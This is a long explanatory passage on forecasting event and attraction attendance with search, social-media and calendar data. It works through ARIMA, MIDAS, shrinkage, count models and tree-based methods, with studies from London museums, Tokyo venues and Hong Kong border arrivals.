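Regression errors on neighbouring days are often related. If a fair draws more people than forecast on Tuesday, perhaps because of a good review, it will probably do so on Wednesday too. *ARIMA* (autoregressive integrated moving average) models forecast a series from its past values, or the changes between them, and from past forecast errors.

To add searches or the calendar, forecasters can combine the two methods. University of New Mexico's *Dynamic regression models*, a set of lecture slides, writes the combination as an ordinary regression whose error term follows an ARIMA model. In the simplest case this is:

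y(t) = β₀ + β₁ · x(t) + η(t), with η(t) = φ · η(t−1) + e(t)

The predictor x(t) could be the number of searches h days earlier. If the regression forecast 20,000 visitors yesterday and 23,000 came, η was 3,000. With φ = 0.5, the model adds 1,500 to today's forecast, 750 to tomorrow's, and only about 23 to the forecast for a week after the miss. Past attendance therefore helps most at short horizons, and an attention signal can add more at longer ones if people search that early. A one-night event has no attendance from previous days, so the ARIMA part contributes nothing.

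Time-series models that include outside predictors are often called ARMAX, ARIMAX or, with seasonal terms, SARIMAX. An early tourism study of this kind, *Forecasting hotel room demand using search engine data* (Pan, Chenguang Wu and Song, 2012), used searches for five phrases to predict hotel demand in one tourist city. It suggested event attendance as another use.

### The London museums

*Forecasting tourist arrivals at attractions* (Volchek, Liu and colleagues, 2019) is one of the broader comparisons of these methods at single attractions. It compares six kinds of model for forecasting visits to five London museums. One naive model repeated the latest value, and another repeated the value from the same season a year earlier. A seasonal time-series model used only past visits, a second version added Google Trends, and a third combined searches and visits recorded at different frequencies.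 The sixth model was a neural network.

Adding Google Trends data made the pure time-series models more accurate, but no model was best in every situation, and accuracy differed between short-term and long-term forecasts. A forecaster therefore has to compare several models at the forecast length the decision requires, rather than adopt the one that was most accurate at another museum. More frequent search data also made weekly predictions possible, and these are more useful than monthly ones for staff planning.

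*Forecasting London Museum Visitors Using Google Trends Data*, an earlier research note by Volchek, Song and colleagues, correlated monthly visits to ten London museums with worldwide searches in the same month. The correlations ranged from 0.36 to 0.86. But a high correlation is a poor guide to how much searches will improve a forecast. *In search of art* (2020) covers 16 British museums and galleries, including all ten from the note, and compares ARIMA models with and without Google searches made in the UK. The table combines the correlations with the average percentage errors for 2010 to 2018.

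| Museum | Correlation of searches and visits | Error, past visits only | Error with searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural History Museum | 0.86 | 7.5% | 6.9% |
| Tate Modern | 0.71 | 12.1% | 8.7% |
| Tate Britain | 0.65 | 21.5% | 13.1% |
| British Museum | 0.48 | 7.8% | 7.2% |
| National Gallery | 0.36 | 11.6% | 12.2% |

The Natural History Museum had the highest correlation between searches and visits, but adding search data brought only a small gain. Families probably search for the museum and visit it in the same school holidays every year, a pattern that a seasonal model already accounts for. At the two Tate galleries, attendance may depend more on which exhibition is showing. Searches can indicate that a popular show has just opened, which past visits can't. Festivals whose line-up changes every year are more like the Tate in this respect.

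Search data improved the estimates only a little at the British Museum and made them slightly worse at the National Gallery. Volchek and colleagues point out that both museums have more international than domestic visitors, and that some international visitors search before the trip and others during it. UK search data also omit searches that visitors made at home in other countries.

The models estimated each month's visits after the month had ended, using that month's searches, because the official figures came out a month later. The estimates are therefore not forecasts in the strict sense, and searches made a month earlier would probably improve them less. But the models were refitted every month on the previous 60 months, so they never used visitor figures from the month they were estimating. Searches for unrelated topics, such as "Holiday" and "Color", did not improve the ARIMA models,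 so the gain did not come merely from adding a predictor.

No method was the most accurate at every institution. The neural networks had larger errors than ARIMA at all 16 when they used only past visits, but smaller errors at three, including the National Gallery, when they also used search data.

### Weekly searches and monthly visits

Search data are often recorded more frequently than attendance data. Averaging four weeks of searches into a monthly figure gives each week the same weight, although the latest week may matter most. Giving each week its own coefficient avoids this but soon requires too many. For example, an annual festival with eight past editions has eight attendance figures, but using the 12 weeks of searches before each edition would require 12 coefficients.

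*Mixed data sampling*, or MIDAS, makes the weights follow a smooth curve:

y(m) = a + b · y(m−1) + g · [w₁ · s₁ + w₂ · s₂ + … + w_K · s_K] + e(m)

Here m is the month or edition, s₁ to s_K are the weekly or daily search figures, and the weights w depend on a few parameters, regardless of how large K is. Suppose four weeks have search indices of 10, 20, 30 and 60. Equal weights give an average of 30, while weights of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 give 38 because the recent surge counts for more.

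*Forecasting tourism demand with an improved mixed data sampling model* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2020) combined MIDAS with a seasonal ARIMA model and used daily search indices to forecast monthly arrivals in Hong Kong from mainland China. The combined model was significantly more accurate than the benchmark.

The extra detail doesn't always help. Qiu, Ansell and Lacka (2022), in *Exploring the Twitter Myth*, modelled monthly visits to the British Museum from 2014 to 2019 with tweets that named the museum:

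| Predictors | MAE, visitors a month |
|---|---|
| Past visits only (ARIMA) | 35,156 |
| Past visits, Google Trends | 29,652 |
| Past visits, monthly tweets | 25,004 |
| Past visits, daily tweets (MIDAS) | 24,804 |
| Past visits, monthly tweets, Google Trends | 21,967 |

Using daily instead of monthly tweets reduced the error by less than 1%. The larger gains in the table are overstated, because Qiu and colleagues fitted every model on all six years and measured its errors on months from those same years. A model with more predictors can fit those months better even if it would forecast new ones worse.

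Their tests also showed that the number of tweets helped to predict visits a month later, and that visits helped to predict tweets. Likes and retweets had no significant predictive power. Qiu and colleagues had removed all tweets that weren't in English, as well as those containing words such as "stolen" and "return", which mostly concerned the museum's disputed artefacts. They probably lost useful data by dropping the other languages, because many of the museum's visitors come from abroad.

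### Many search terms

With 30 search terms and ten lags of each, a regression has 300 coefficients to estimate, far too many for a fair that lasts 60 days. *Shrinkage* methods add a penalty for large coefficients to the sum of squared errors:

ridge: squared errors + λ · (b₁² + b₂² + …)

lasso: squared errors + λ · (|b₁| + |b₂| + …)

A larger λ means more shrinkage, and forecasters usually choose the value that works best on past days left out of the fitting. If the search terms are on the same scale and uncorrelated, ridge multiplies all their ordinary coefficients by the same factor, while lasso moves each one towards zero by the same amount and stops at zero. With ordinary coefficients of 0.50, 0.12 and 0.05, a ridge factor of 0.8 gives 0.40, 0.096 and 0.04. A lasso amount of 0.10 gives 0.40, 0.02 and 0, which removes the last term from the model.

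Lasso tends to keep only one of two similar terms, such as "fireworks time" and "fireworks start", and which one may be a matter of chance. The *elastic net* combines the lasso and ridge penalties and is more likely to keep both terms. *Post-lasso* uses lasso only to select terms, then estimates their coefficients with an ordinary regression so that they are not shrunk.

Tian and colleagues used these methods for their daily forecasts at Mount Longhu. Their post-lasso model with online data had a root mean squared error 47% lower than that of time-series models without online data. The models differed in both data and estimation method, so some of the gain may come from better selection of predictors rather than from the online data.

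A *composite index* avoids the problem by merging the search terms before the regression, which then needs only one coefficient for them. *Recovery-Informed Forecasting Strategy Enhancement* (2026) adds up Baidu indices for travel, food, hotels, visas and the names of cities and attractions, and uses the previous month's total to forecast Chinese tourism abroad. One version of its method multiplies the index by a predicted ratio of tourists to searches.

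Wen and colleagues built their indices with a dynamic factor model, which extracts the movement that many search terms share. The index rises sharply if searches for trains, hotels and tickets all rise together, but hardly changes if celebrity gossip causes a jump in one term. However, the shared movement may just reflect the ordinary holiday season, which the calendar already predicts. For an event with five past editions, an organiser probably can't do better than a sum of a few well-chosen terms. Lasso becomes worthwhile with hundreds of days of attendance data.

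### Poisson models for counts

Attendance is a count, so it can't be negative or fractional, and for small venues it is sometimes zero. One of the Orléans museums had an average of 16 visitors a day. *Poisson regression* handles such data without adding 1 to attendance. It assumes that attendance varies randomly around an expected value μ(t), and models the logarithm of that value:

ln μ(t) = a + c · calendar(t) + d · weather(t) + g · ln s(t−h)

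The coefficient g is still an elasticity, and the model forecasts average attendance directly. If a regression predicts log attendance instead, converting its forecasts back into visitors gives the median, which is lower than the average. The median is about 4% lower if the regression's errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.3.

The Poisson model assumes that the variance equals the mean. For an expected crowd of 10,000, this implies a standard deviation of 100, or 1%, which is far too small for most events because people don't decide independently whether to attend. They come in families, and the same storm keeps thousands at home. A *negative binomial* model allows for this with a variance of μ + α · μ². With α = 0.04, the standard deviation for the same crowd is about 2,000, or 20%. The forecast itself may hardly change, but a police planner who relied on the Poisson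 range would greatly underestimate the uncertainty.

### Where linear models break

In data for a whole city, the attention signal is zero on most days, when there is no major event, and extremely high for a few events. A linear model has to apply the same coefficient to all of these values.

In an invented example, ten small concerts each get 5,000 likes and bring 2,000 extra visitors to a city, while a superstar's concert gets 500,000 likes and brings 20,000. The small concerts bring 0.4 visitors per like and the superstar's brings 0.04. A least-squares fit depends almost entirely on the superstar's concert, because it has 100 times as many likes as each of the others. The best-fitting line through zero has a slope of about 0.04, so the model forecasts only about 200 extra visitors for each small concert. For another star with a million likes, it forecasts about 40,000, even if the stadium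 holds 25,000.

Taking the logarithm of likes doesn't solve the problem. On that scale, the step from no likes to 5,000 is almost twice as large as the step from 5,000 to 500,000. The best line through zero now forecasts about 4,100 visitors for a small concert, twice the true number, and 6,300 for the superstar, less than a third of the true number. The same weakness appears in real data. In Hong Kong, Wang and colleagues found that linear regression and ARIMA did worse with popularity data than with a simple count of events.

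A separate constant for event days lets the line fit both sizes of concert, but it then forecasts about −4,300 visitors for a concert with 1,000 likes. Modeling event days on their own, with logarithms of both likes and extra visitors, works better. The elasticity is then 0.5, and the forecast for 1,000 likes is a plausible 900 visitors. But that elasticity depends entirely on the superstar's concert. If it had drawn 10,000 people instead of 20,000, the elasticity would have been 0.35, and the forecast for a singer with a million likes would fall from about 28,000 to 13,000.

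## Adding attention to tree-based models

A decision tree fits the ten small concerts and the superstar's better than a straight line does. It sorts past days into groups with a series of yes-or-no questions, and its forecast for a new day is the average attendance of the group that day falls into. Splitting the days at 2,500 likes and again at 250,000 gives three groups, with forecasts of 0, 2,000 and 20,000 extra visitors. The superstar's concert no longer distorts the forecast for the small ones. But the forecast for another star with a million likes is also 20,000, because a tree can only forecast averages of past days.

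### A single tree

A hypothetical riverside park illustrates how software chooses the questions in a decision tree. Searches for the park rise before popular events, but also on quiet days when tickets for a later event go on sale.

| Number of days | Event that day | Searches | Visitors per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | No | 200 | 10,000 |
| 2 | No | 800 | 10,000 |
| 2 | Yes | 200 | 20,000 |
| 2 | Yes | 800 | 60,000 |

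The software tries every predictor and every possible dividing line, and keeps the question that gives the smallest sum of squared errors when the forecast for each side is that side's average. With visitors in thousands, that sum is 3,400 before any split, 2,600 after a split by searches and 1,600 after a split by event, so the event question comes first. The quiet days all have the same number of visitors, so only the event days need another split, this time by searches. The finished tree has three end groups, called *leaves*, with forecasts of 10,000, 20,000 and 60,000.

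Searches now matter only on days with an event. A linear regression with one term for events and one for searches can't reproduce this, because it gives searches the same effect on every day. Its best fit for days without an event is 0 visitors when searches are low and 20,000 when they are high. For event days, it is 30,000 and 50,000. To capture the pattern, the forecaster would have to know about it and add a term for searches on event days.

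### Forests and boosting

A single tree can change a lot when a few days in its training data change. A *random forest* reduces this problem by averaging hundreds of trees. *Automated univariate time series forecasting with regression trees* (Martínez and Frías, 2026) explains that the trees differ because each uses a random sample of the past days, drawn with replacement, and each split considers only a random selection of the predictors.

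Averaging also lowers the forecasts for the busiest days. If each sample contains eight draws from the park's eight days, about one sample in ten includes neither of the two busiest days. Trees grown on those samples forecast at most 20,000 visitors for a similarly busy day, while the rest forecast 60,000, so the forest's average is about 56,000.

Friedman (2001), in *Greedy Function Approximation*, set out *gradient boosting*, in which each new tree corrects the ones before it. For squared errors, the update is:

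Fₘ(x) = Fₘ₋₁(x) + ν · hₘ(x)

Here x stands for the predictors, Fₘ₋₁ is the forecast so far, hₘ is a small tree fitted to that forecast's errors, and ν is the *learning rate*, the share of each correction added to the forecast. The table shows two rounds for the park with ν = 0.5 and two-leaf trees.

| Type of day | Actual visitors | Start | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet, few searches | 10,000 | 25,000 | 17,500 | 12,500 |
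| Quiet, many searches | 10,000 | 25,000 | 17,500 | 22,500 |
| Event, few searches | 20,000 | 25,000 | 32,500 | 27,500 |
| Event, many searches | 60,000 | 25,000 | 32,500 | 37,500 |

The starting forecast is the overall average, which is 15,000 too high on quiet days and, on average, 15,000 too low on event days. The first tree therefore splits the days by whether there is an event, and the model corrects each forecast by half that amount, lowering it by 7,500 on quiet days and raising it by 7,500 on event days. The new forecasts are still, on average, 10,000 too high on days with few searches and 10,000 too low on days with many, so the second tree splits the days by searches, and the model lowers or raises the forecasts by 5,000.

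The second round made the forecast worse for quiet days with many searches, and further rounds would not fix this. Each two-leaf tree uses one predictor and the model sums the trees, so its forecasts approach the regression's forecasts of 0, 20,000, 30,000 and 50,000. Friedman points out that a tree with J leaves can combine at most J − 1 predictors. With three-leaf trees, each round halves every error in this example, and after ten rounds the largest is about 34 visitors.

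In practice ν is usually 0.1 or less, which requires more trees but tends to give better forecasts. In one of Friedman's simulations, the model's lowest error with ν = 1 was 48% of the error of a constant forecast, reached after 15 trees. With ν = 0.125, its lowest error was 32% of the constant forecast's, reached after 146 trees.

According to *Physics-informed machine learning* (2025), boosting usually outperforms random forests but has more settings to adjust. Boosted trees did best among the five models Wang and colleagues compared in Hong Kong, and Zhou and colleagues used them for their one-hour forecasts from Baidu Map. An organiser without time to tune a model may be better off with a random forest, since forests tend to work well with default settings.

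### Why trees suit attention data

A boosted model can learn the curve linking attention to attendance without the forecaster choosing its shape in advance. If likes make no difference below 1,000, matter a lot up to 50,000 and then stop mattering because the hall is full, the model can approximate that shape with a series of steps, whereas a regression would need the right transformation first.

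Taking the logarithm of a predictor, or multiplying it by a positive constant, makes almost no difference to a tree, because the days stay in the same order. The split still separates the park's 200 and 800 searches. New values between those two can be classified differently after taking logarithms, because software usually puts the dividing line midway. The midpoint is 500 searches on the original scale but 400 on the logarithmic one, so a day with 450 searches would change sides.

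The forecaster still has to put old and new Google Trends downloads on the same scale, because a split at 50 index points in one download may correspond to 25 in the next.

Trees can also let the effect of one predictor depend on another without an added interaction term. Rain keeps people away from an outdoor concert but hardly affects a trade fair, and it may matter differently on a day without events. A tree that splits on whether there is an event, then whether it is outdoors, then whether rain is forecast can separate these cases with four leaves, but it needs enough past examples of each. If it rained at only one of 20 outdoor concerts, the rain leaf contains a single concert, and anything else unusual about that evening becomes part of the estimated effect of rain.

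### Useful predictors

A tree splits on one predictor at a time, so it is poorly suited to arithmetic between predictors. If this year's and last year's searches are in separate columns, the tree needs a series of splits, one for each level of last year's searches, to capture whether searches have risen. It is better to calculate the comparison beforehand. The table shows four useful predictors for an invented festival, two weeks before it opens.

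| Predictor | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Level | Searches in the last seven days | 6,000 |
| Growth over seven days | 6,000 ÷ 4,000 in the seven days before | 1.5 |
| Ratio to last year's festival | 6,000 ÷ 5,000 at the same lead time | 1.2 |
| Days to opening | Opening date minus today's date | 14 |

The level of attention helps distinguish large events from small ones. Growth in attention may show that interest is building earlier or faster than usual, and comparing whole weeks keeps weekends from distorting it. The ratio to last year's festival means much the same for a village fair as for a city festival, so a model can learn from both. Days to opening affects how the other three should be read, because 6,000 searches a week may be unusually high a month before the festival but low three days before.

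Ratios are unreliable when the counts are small. A rise from 2 searches to 6 gives the same ratio as a rise from 2,000 to 6,000. Adding a constant such as 50 to both counts reduces the first ratio from 3 to 1.08 but the second only to 2.95.

### Record crowds

The main weakness of trees is that they do not extend trends. A leaf's forecast is an average of past attendance, so a single tree can never forecast more than the highest attendance in its training data. Boosted trees add up many corrections, so this limit is not exact for them, but in practice their forecasts stop at about the same level. In *Global tree forecasters collapse at the hierarchical aggregate*, Islam and Mohammed (2026) trained boosted trees on many individual series, then used them to forecast the much larger total. In 48 models fitted to simulated data, no forecast exceeded the largest training value.

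If a forecast can't exceed the old record, the size of the miss has a minimum:

miss, as a share of actual attendance ≥ 1 − 1 ÷ g

where g is actual attendance divided by the old record. For a festival with a record of 100,000 that draws 180,000 people, g is 1.8 and the forecast is at least 44% too low. Real misses tend to be larger, because the top leaf averages the record with other busy days. In Islam and Mohammed's simulations, the error was 34% when the total was only 1.15 times the training maximum, and 59% when it was twice as large. A festival that breaks its own record is a milder case than a total the model never trained on, so these figures probably overstate the problem for most organisers.

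A common remedy is to predict the ratio of attendance to a baseline forecast instead of attendance. If this year's baseline is 100,000 and the trees predict a ratio of 1.8, the final forecast is 180,000, even if no past event was that large.

The model still can't predict a ratio higher than any in its training data. If no event in that data exceeded its baseline by more than 30%, the forecast for a festival with a baseline of 100,000 can't go above about 130,000. Adding other events can raise this limit, since a village fair that grew from 5,000 to 9,000 visitors has a ratio of 1.8. But a village fair can nearly double more easily than a festival whose site and trains are already full. Errors in the baseline also change the forecast proportionally. If the baseline is last year's attendance and a storm cut that to 50,000, a ratio of 1.8 gives a forecast of only 90,000.

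Subtracting the baseline is sometimes safer than dividing by it. Martínez and Frías tested both on 23,000 yearly series, without attention data. About three quarters of the series moved outside their past range in the test period. The table shows a single tree's average error as a multiple of the typical error from copying the previous year's value in the training data.

| What the tree forecasts | Average error |
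|---|---|
| The value itself | 7.9 |
| Ratio to the average of recent values | 4.6 |
| Difference from the average of recent values | 3.4 |

In an artificial series that rose by steady amounts, the ratio forecast rose too fast. Errors in ratios can also compound when each forecast becomes the baseline for the next. If the ratio is 10% too high three times in a row, the last forecast is 33% too high. Islam and Mohammed found that errors from a ratio target grew out of control in this way on one of their datasets, while forecasts of the difference from the same month a year earlier remained stable. But ratios are still more practical for events of very different sizes, because an extra 10,000 visitors is a much larger change for a village fair than for a city festival.

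When a forecast is a predicted ratio multiplied by a search index, as in *Recovery-Informed Forecasting Strategy Enhancement*, record search volume can produce a record forecast even if people search only out of curiosity.

Another option is to let a straight line handle size and use trees to correct its errors. Santanam, Trasatti and colleagues (2021), in *Public Transit for Special Events*, tried this with passengers entering two Atlanta stations after basketball, football and soccer games. Their line was:

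passengers = −1,201 + 0.1739 × attendance

For 70,000 spectators it gives about 11,000 passengers, and it would continue to rise for a larger crowd. They tested each model on one event day at a time, after fitting it to the others:

| Model | MAE, passengers |
|---|---|
| Line with attendance only | 509 |
| Random forest with all predictors | 582 |
| Line, with a forest correcting its errors | 506 |

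The forest alone did worse than the linear model, even though it also used the type of game, the month, other events that day and even the margin of victory, which isn't known before a game. Correcting the linear model with a forest reduced its error by only three passengers. The study had 134 event days, more than most organisers will ever have, and attendance already explained most of the differences between them. *Forecasting with Hyper-Trees* (2024) combines the two approaches in a more elaborate way, using trees to set the parameters of a time-series model that can continue a trend.

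### Few events and recent days

With few events, a tree can easily fit a coincidence. Suppose a festival has five past editions, two of them large. A predictor unrelated to attendance has a 20% chance of separating the large editions from the other three, because its two highest or two lowest values may happen to fall in those years. With 20 such predictors, the chance that at least one does so is about 99%. A tree that split on that predictor would classify all five past editions correctly but would not help the organiser predict next year's attendance.

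Adding a row for every day before each event doesn't make up for having few events, because ten festivals with 28 days of searches each provide 280 rows but only ten attendance figures.

Shallow trees reduce the risk of overfitting because they have fewer leaves, each with more events. Friedman compared tree sizes on 100 simulated problems. Trees with 6 or 11 leaves had errors about 2% above those of the best tree size for each problem, compared with 23% for trees with two leaves and 4% for trees with 21. He had 5,000 training observations for each problem, so a forecaster with 30 events should probably start with smaller trees, perhaps with three or four leaves.

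Setting a minimum number of days per leaf also helps, but it can make the tree underestimate rare large crowds. With a minimum of five, three days with 60,000 visitors might have to share a leaf with two days of 20,000, and the tree would forecast 44,000 for all five.

During a long event, the forecaster can give recent days more weight so that the model follows changes in the number of visitors per search. Suppose the weight halves every 30 days and a leaf contains two days, one from 60 days ago with 20,000 visitors and the latest with 30,000. The leaf's forecast is then 28,000 instead of 25,000. The same rule would work poorly for an annual festival, because last year's edition would have a weight of only about 0.0002. Reducing the weight a little with each edition makes more sense for such a festival.

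Weights can also keep many quiet days from outweighing a few event days in a model. In Islam and Mohammed's business data, the rows for the total were a tiny minority among about 211,000 others, and removing their extra weight raised the error from 15% to 80%. However, extra weight can let a few unusual events dominate the model, as happened with CityOutlook.

### Tweets about future events at nine Tokyo-area venues

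Tsukada and colleagues tested boosted trees on daily attention data for the nine largest sports venues and concert halls in Tokyo and neighbouring Kanagawa. They measured crowds with location data from phone apps, which gave hourly estimates of the number of people in a 250-by-250-metre square around each venue. They trained the models on data from December 2014 to November 2017 and forecast the following 12 months, one day at a time.

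For each venue and day, the researchers collected earlier tweets that named both the venue and the date. They drew on an archive of about 2.5 million public accounts, allowed for alternative venue names and removed duplicates. They then counted how often each of the 5,000 most frequent words appeared. These counts and the previous week's hourly crowd sizes went into 24 boosted models, one for each hour of the next day. Each model had 5,168 predictors for about 1,100 training days, far too many for an ordinary regression.

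The boosted trees with tweets reduced the MAE by 20% to 50% compared with an autoregression and a long short-term memory network, both of which used only past crowd sizes. Tsukada and colleagues also ran their model without tweets and got larger errors on event days, so the improvement doesn't come only from using trees.

Each model was also tested on how many event days it identified. A day counted as an event day if its peak crowd exceeded the venue's usual daily peak by more than 5,000 people.

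| Venue | Event days in the test | Found by autoregression | Found by trees with tweets | Share of the trees' alarms that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokyo Dome | 174 | 61% | 91% | 86% |
| Yokohama Stadium | 80 | 51% | 91% | 90% |
| Nissan Stadium | 10 | 0% | 80% | 73% |
| Yokohama Arena | 43 | 14% | 40% | 55% |
| Nippon Budokan | 67 | 12% | 37% | 56% |

At Tokyo Dome, the trees missed about 16 event days and raised about 26 false alarms. The autoregression did fairly well there, probably because baseball teams often play at home for several days in a row, so a crowd one day makes a crowd the next day more likely. At the Nippon Budokan, a concert hall, the trees missed about 42 of 67 event days.

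The difference is partly due to the words in the tweets. Tweets about baseball at Tokyo Dome often repeat "Giants", the home team, and "18", for a 6 p.m. start. Concert tweets name a different performer each time, and a tree can't use a name that wasn't in its training data. The number of searches for the performer might work better, because a model can apply what it learned from one artist's popularity to another's.

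Forecasting two or three days ahead increased errors at all nine venues, with the largest increase between one day and two. Many useful tweets may appear only the day before an event. Crowd data from that day may also help, for example if people are already gathering at the venue.

As in the Buffalo subway study, none of the comparison models had an event calendar, so the test can't separate the value of knowing that an event will take place from the value of knowing how popular it is. Much of the gain at Tokyo Dome probably came from knowing that an event would take place, since a fixture list also contains the team and the starting time. In the master's thesis *Forecasting Population at Gathering Places with Microblog Posts Referring to Future Events*, Tsukada (2021) extended the study to 15 places and found no clear relation between the number of matching tweets and the size of the crowd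 there. Some of the tweets had nothing to do with attendance, such as announcements of an upcoming DVD of a Tokyo Dome concert.

Tsukada left out event schedules because many places don't publish one, and because gatherings such as demonstrations and cherry-blossom picnics don't appear in any. The thesis gives mixed evidence that tweets can fill this gap. With a different definition of event days, the trees detected 77% of them at Ueno Park, a popular place to see the blossoms, compared with 67% for autoregression. Outside the National Diet Building, where demonstrators gather, the trees detected 67%, compared with 71% for autoregression. Both places had fewer than 4,000 matching tweets in the training data, while Tokyo Dome had more than 80,000.

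## Word of mouth during events with several sessions

The tweets in Tsukada's thesis date from before each event, when people could only write about what they expected. If a concert runs for three nights or an exposition for six months, early visitors can tell others about it while there is still time to go. Some of those people then attend and post about it too. Posts made during the run are therefore partly a cause of attendance and partly a result of it, and a forecaster who already has the attendance figures needs to know how much the posts add to a forecast based on those figures.

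### The feedback loop

Much of the research on this loop is about films, which open on a fixed date, run for weeks and have published takings. Dellarocas, Awad and Zhang (2004), in *Exploring the Value of Online Reviews to Organizations*, adapted the Bass model, a standard model of how new products spread. In weekly steps, and with visitors in place of revenue, their version is roughly:

new visitors(t) = (N − visitors so far) · (p · δᵗ⁻¹ + q · recent visitors)

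Here N is the number of people who might ever go, p is the strength of publicity, q is the strength of word of mouth, and δ sets how fast both fade. "Recent visitors" is the sum of the visitors from all earlier weeks, with each week's number multiplied by δ once for every week that has passed. The table shows an invented exhibition with N = 100,000, p = 0.05, q = 0.00002 and δ = 0.5. The percentages are shares of the people who have not yet visited.

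| Week | Drawn by publicity | Drawn by word of mouth | New visitors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 0% | 5,000 |
| 2 | 2.5% | 5.0% | 7,100 |
| 3 | 1.3% | 9.6% | 9,600 |
| 4 | 0.6% | 14.4% | 11,700 |
| 5 | 0.3% | 18.9% | 12,800 |
| 6 | 0.2% | 22.3% | 12,100 |
| 7 | 0.1% | 23.2% | 9,700 |

Attendance peaks in week 5 because the exhibition is running out of new visitors, even though word of mouth is still getting stronger. Extending the first three weeks' growth in a straight line would give about 16,400 visitors in week 6, over a third too many. Repeat visits would delay the peak.

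Duan, Gu and Whinston (2008), in *The Dynamics of Online Word-of-Mouth and Product Sales*, jointly estimated the effect of word of mouth on sales and of sales on word of mouth. They used daily takings and user reviews on Yahoo! Movies for 71 films over their first six weeks.

| Change | Same day | Next day | Day after that |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takings, after 10% more reviews | +6.3% | +1.7% | +1.0% |
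| Reviews, after 10% higher takings | +4.2% | +1.6% | −0.2% |

Suppose something other than higher takings, such as a link on a popular website, raises the number of reviews by 10%. Takings that day rise by 6.3%, which brings 2.6% more reviews, which raise takings again. Each round is about a quarter of the one before, so reviews rise by about 13.6% in total that day. Counting later days as well, this feedback roughly doubles the initial increase.

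A forecaster can use only part of this effect, because it is largest on the day the reviews are written, and a forecast made on Friday can't include Saturday's reviews. The estimates also assume that yesterday's takings affect today's only through reviews. If a school holiday fills cinemas two days running, the model may count the second day's high takings as an effect of reviews.

Posts are even less informative when gate counts are available. If every 100 visitors to a fair write two posts, a forecaster who has the gate counts learns nothing new from the number of posts. Posts add information when the number per visitor changes, for instance because a new attraction gives people more to write about.

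### Volume and tone

Researchers distinguish the volume of talk (the number of posts or reviews) from its tone (how favourable they are). Duan and colleagues found that a film's average rating had no direct effect on takings. Better ratings on a given day went with more reviews, and more reviews went with higher takings, so tone affected takings only through volume. When they ignored the feedback between reviews and takings and fitted an ordinary regression, the film's overall rating wrongly appeared to affect takings.

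Dellarocas and colleagues reached a different conclusion about tone. They estimated p and q for 80 films from 2002 and tried to predict both from the first week's ratings. The number of ratings mostly tracked publicity. Together with the share of filmgoers who posted a rating, it explained 68% to 88% of the variation in p. The average rating was the most important predictor of q. Ratings data explained about half of the variation in q, and adding box-office figures barely improved this.

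The two results are compatible, because Duan and colleagues removed all lasting differences between films and looked only at daily changes. A good film has good ratings throughout its run, so their estimates exclude that advantage. Dellarocas and colleagues compared films with one another, and tone helps predict those differences. An organiser might therefore use the tone of the first week's posts to judge whether attendance will hold up better than at last year's fair, and the volume of posts to adjust the forecast each day.

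The first posts may not represent all visitors, though. Film ratings were systematically too high on the opening weekend, probably because devoted fans go first. Three quarters of the site's users were men, but women's ratings predicted word of mouth far better. A smaller share of viewers rated heavily publicised films, so a ratio of visitors to posts estimated at a little-known fair may be too low for a famous one.

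Dellarocas and colleagues treated reviews as a measurable sign of conversations that mostly happen elsewhere, and did not argue that reviews themselves bring people in. Reviews can still be used for forecasting as long as they stay proportional to those conversations.

Duan and colleagues noticed that posts from before a film's release mainly express expectations, while later ones report experience. In *How are PreLaunch online movie reviews related to box office revenues?*, Guan, Ho and colleagues (2024) studied how pre-release posts develop over time and related the pattern to later takings. The Hong Kong study of public events focuses on the difference between promotion beforehand and reports afterwards.

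### Rednote likes and visitors to Hong Kong

Wang and colleagues forecast how many visitors from mainland China would enter Hong Kong each day, using data from 1 March 2023 to 15 May 2024. They collected concerts, exhibitions, sports competitions and fireworks displays from the listings site Timable and from official lists. They dropped events at small venues and those with more than 30 sessions, since these seemed unlikely to draw a sudden crowd across the border. This left 369 events with 1,112 sessions, or about two and a half a day.

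GPT-4 extracted each session's date and time from the listings' free text, summarised the descriptions, sorted the events by type and matched the Rednote posts to events. An event's popularity is the sum of likes and saves on its matched posts, which the study calls "likes". Likes on posts from before the event count as promotion, and those on posts written after a session count as word of mouth for the remaining sessions.

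The study assumes that someone who reads about the first night could go to any later one, so it divides the likes equally among the remaining sessions. With N sessions, and L₁ for the likes on posts written between sessions 1 and 2, L₂ for those between sessions 2 and 3, and so on:

score of session n = L₁ ÷ (N − 1) + L₂ ÷ (N − 2) + … + Lₙ₋₁ ÷ (N − n + 1)

For example, posts about a four-night concert might get 3,000 likes after the first night, 1,000 after the second and 600 after the third. The second night's score is then 3,000 ÷ 3 = 1,000, the third's is 3,000 ÷ 3 + 1,000 ÷ 2 = 1,500, and the fourth's is 1,000 + 500 + 600 = 2,100. The first night has no score, and neither does a single-session event.

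The formula's score partly measures how close the event is to closing. It rises towards the end of every run, even if people talk about the event no more than before, because the likes are divided among fewer remaining sessions. With a steady 900 likes after each night, the scores for nights two to four are 300, 750 and 1,650.

### What the likes added

Wang and colleagues compared five sets of predictors. The first includes the calendar, the weather and the recent trend in arrivals, with no information about events. The second adds the number of events of each type. The other three replace those counts with the popularity of each event type, measured by all likes together, by likes on promotional posts only, or by promotion and word of mouth as separate predictors. The models forecast one day ahead. XGBoost is another version of gradient boosting.

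MAE, in visitors a day:

| Predictors | Boosted trees | XGBoost | Random forest | Linear regression | ARIMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No events | 9,500 | 9,389 | 9,717 | 12,292 | 11,162 |
| Event counts | 9,078 | 8,780 | 9,713 | 12,244 | 10,760 |
| Overall popularity | 8,784 | 9,605 | 9,642 | 12,950 | 12,154 |
| Promotion | 8,905 | 8,779 | 9,642 | 12,561 | 11,287 |
| Promotion and word of mouth | 8,549 | 8,681 | 9,587 | 12,907 | 11,517 |

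R-squared, in per cent:

| Predictors | Boosted trees | XGBoost | Random forest | Linear regression | ARIMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No events | 80.4 | 80.7 | 79.6 | 62.7 | 67.1 |
| Event counts | 83.9 | 84.1 | 80.3 | 64.6 | 70.9 |
| Overall popularity | 84.7 | 84.1 | 80.4 | 36.2 | 37.4 |
| Promotion | 84.6 | 84.0 | 80.5 | 59.5 | 68.7 |
| Promotion and word of mouth | 85.7 | 84.8 | 80.5 | 59.1 | 68.2 |

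With event data, the best model's error is 10% lower than without it, but nearly half of that improvement comes from the event counts, which anyone can get from a calendar. Adding likes to the counts cuts the boosted trees' error by 5.8%, or 529 visitors a day across the whole border, and most of this reduction comes from word of mouth.
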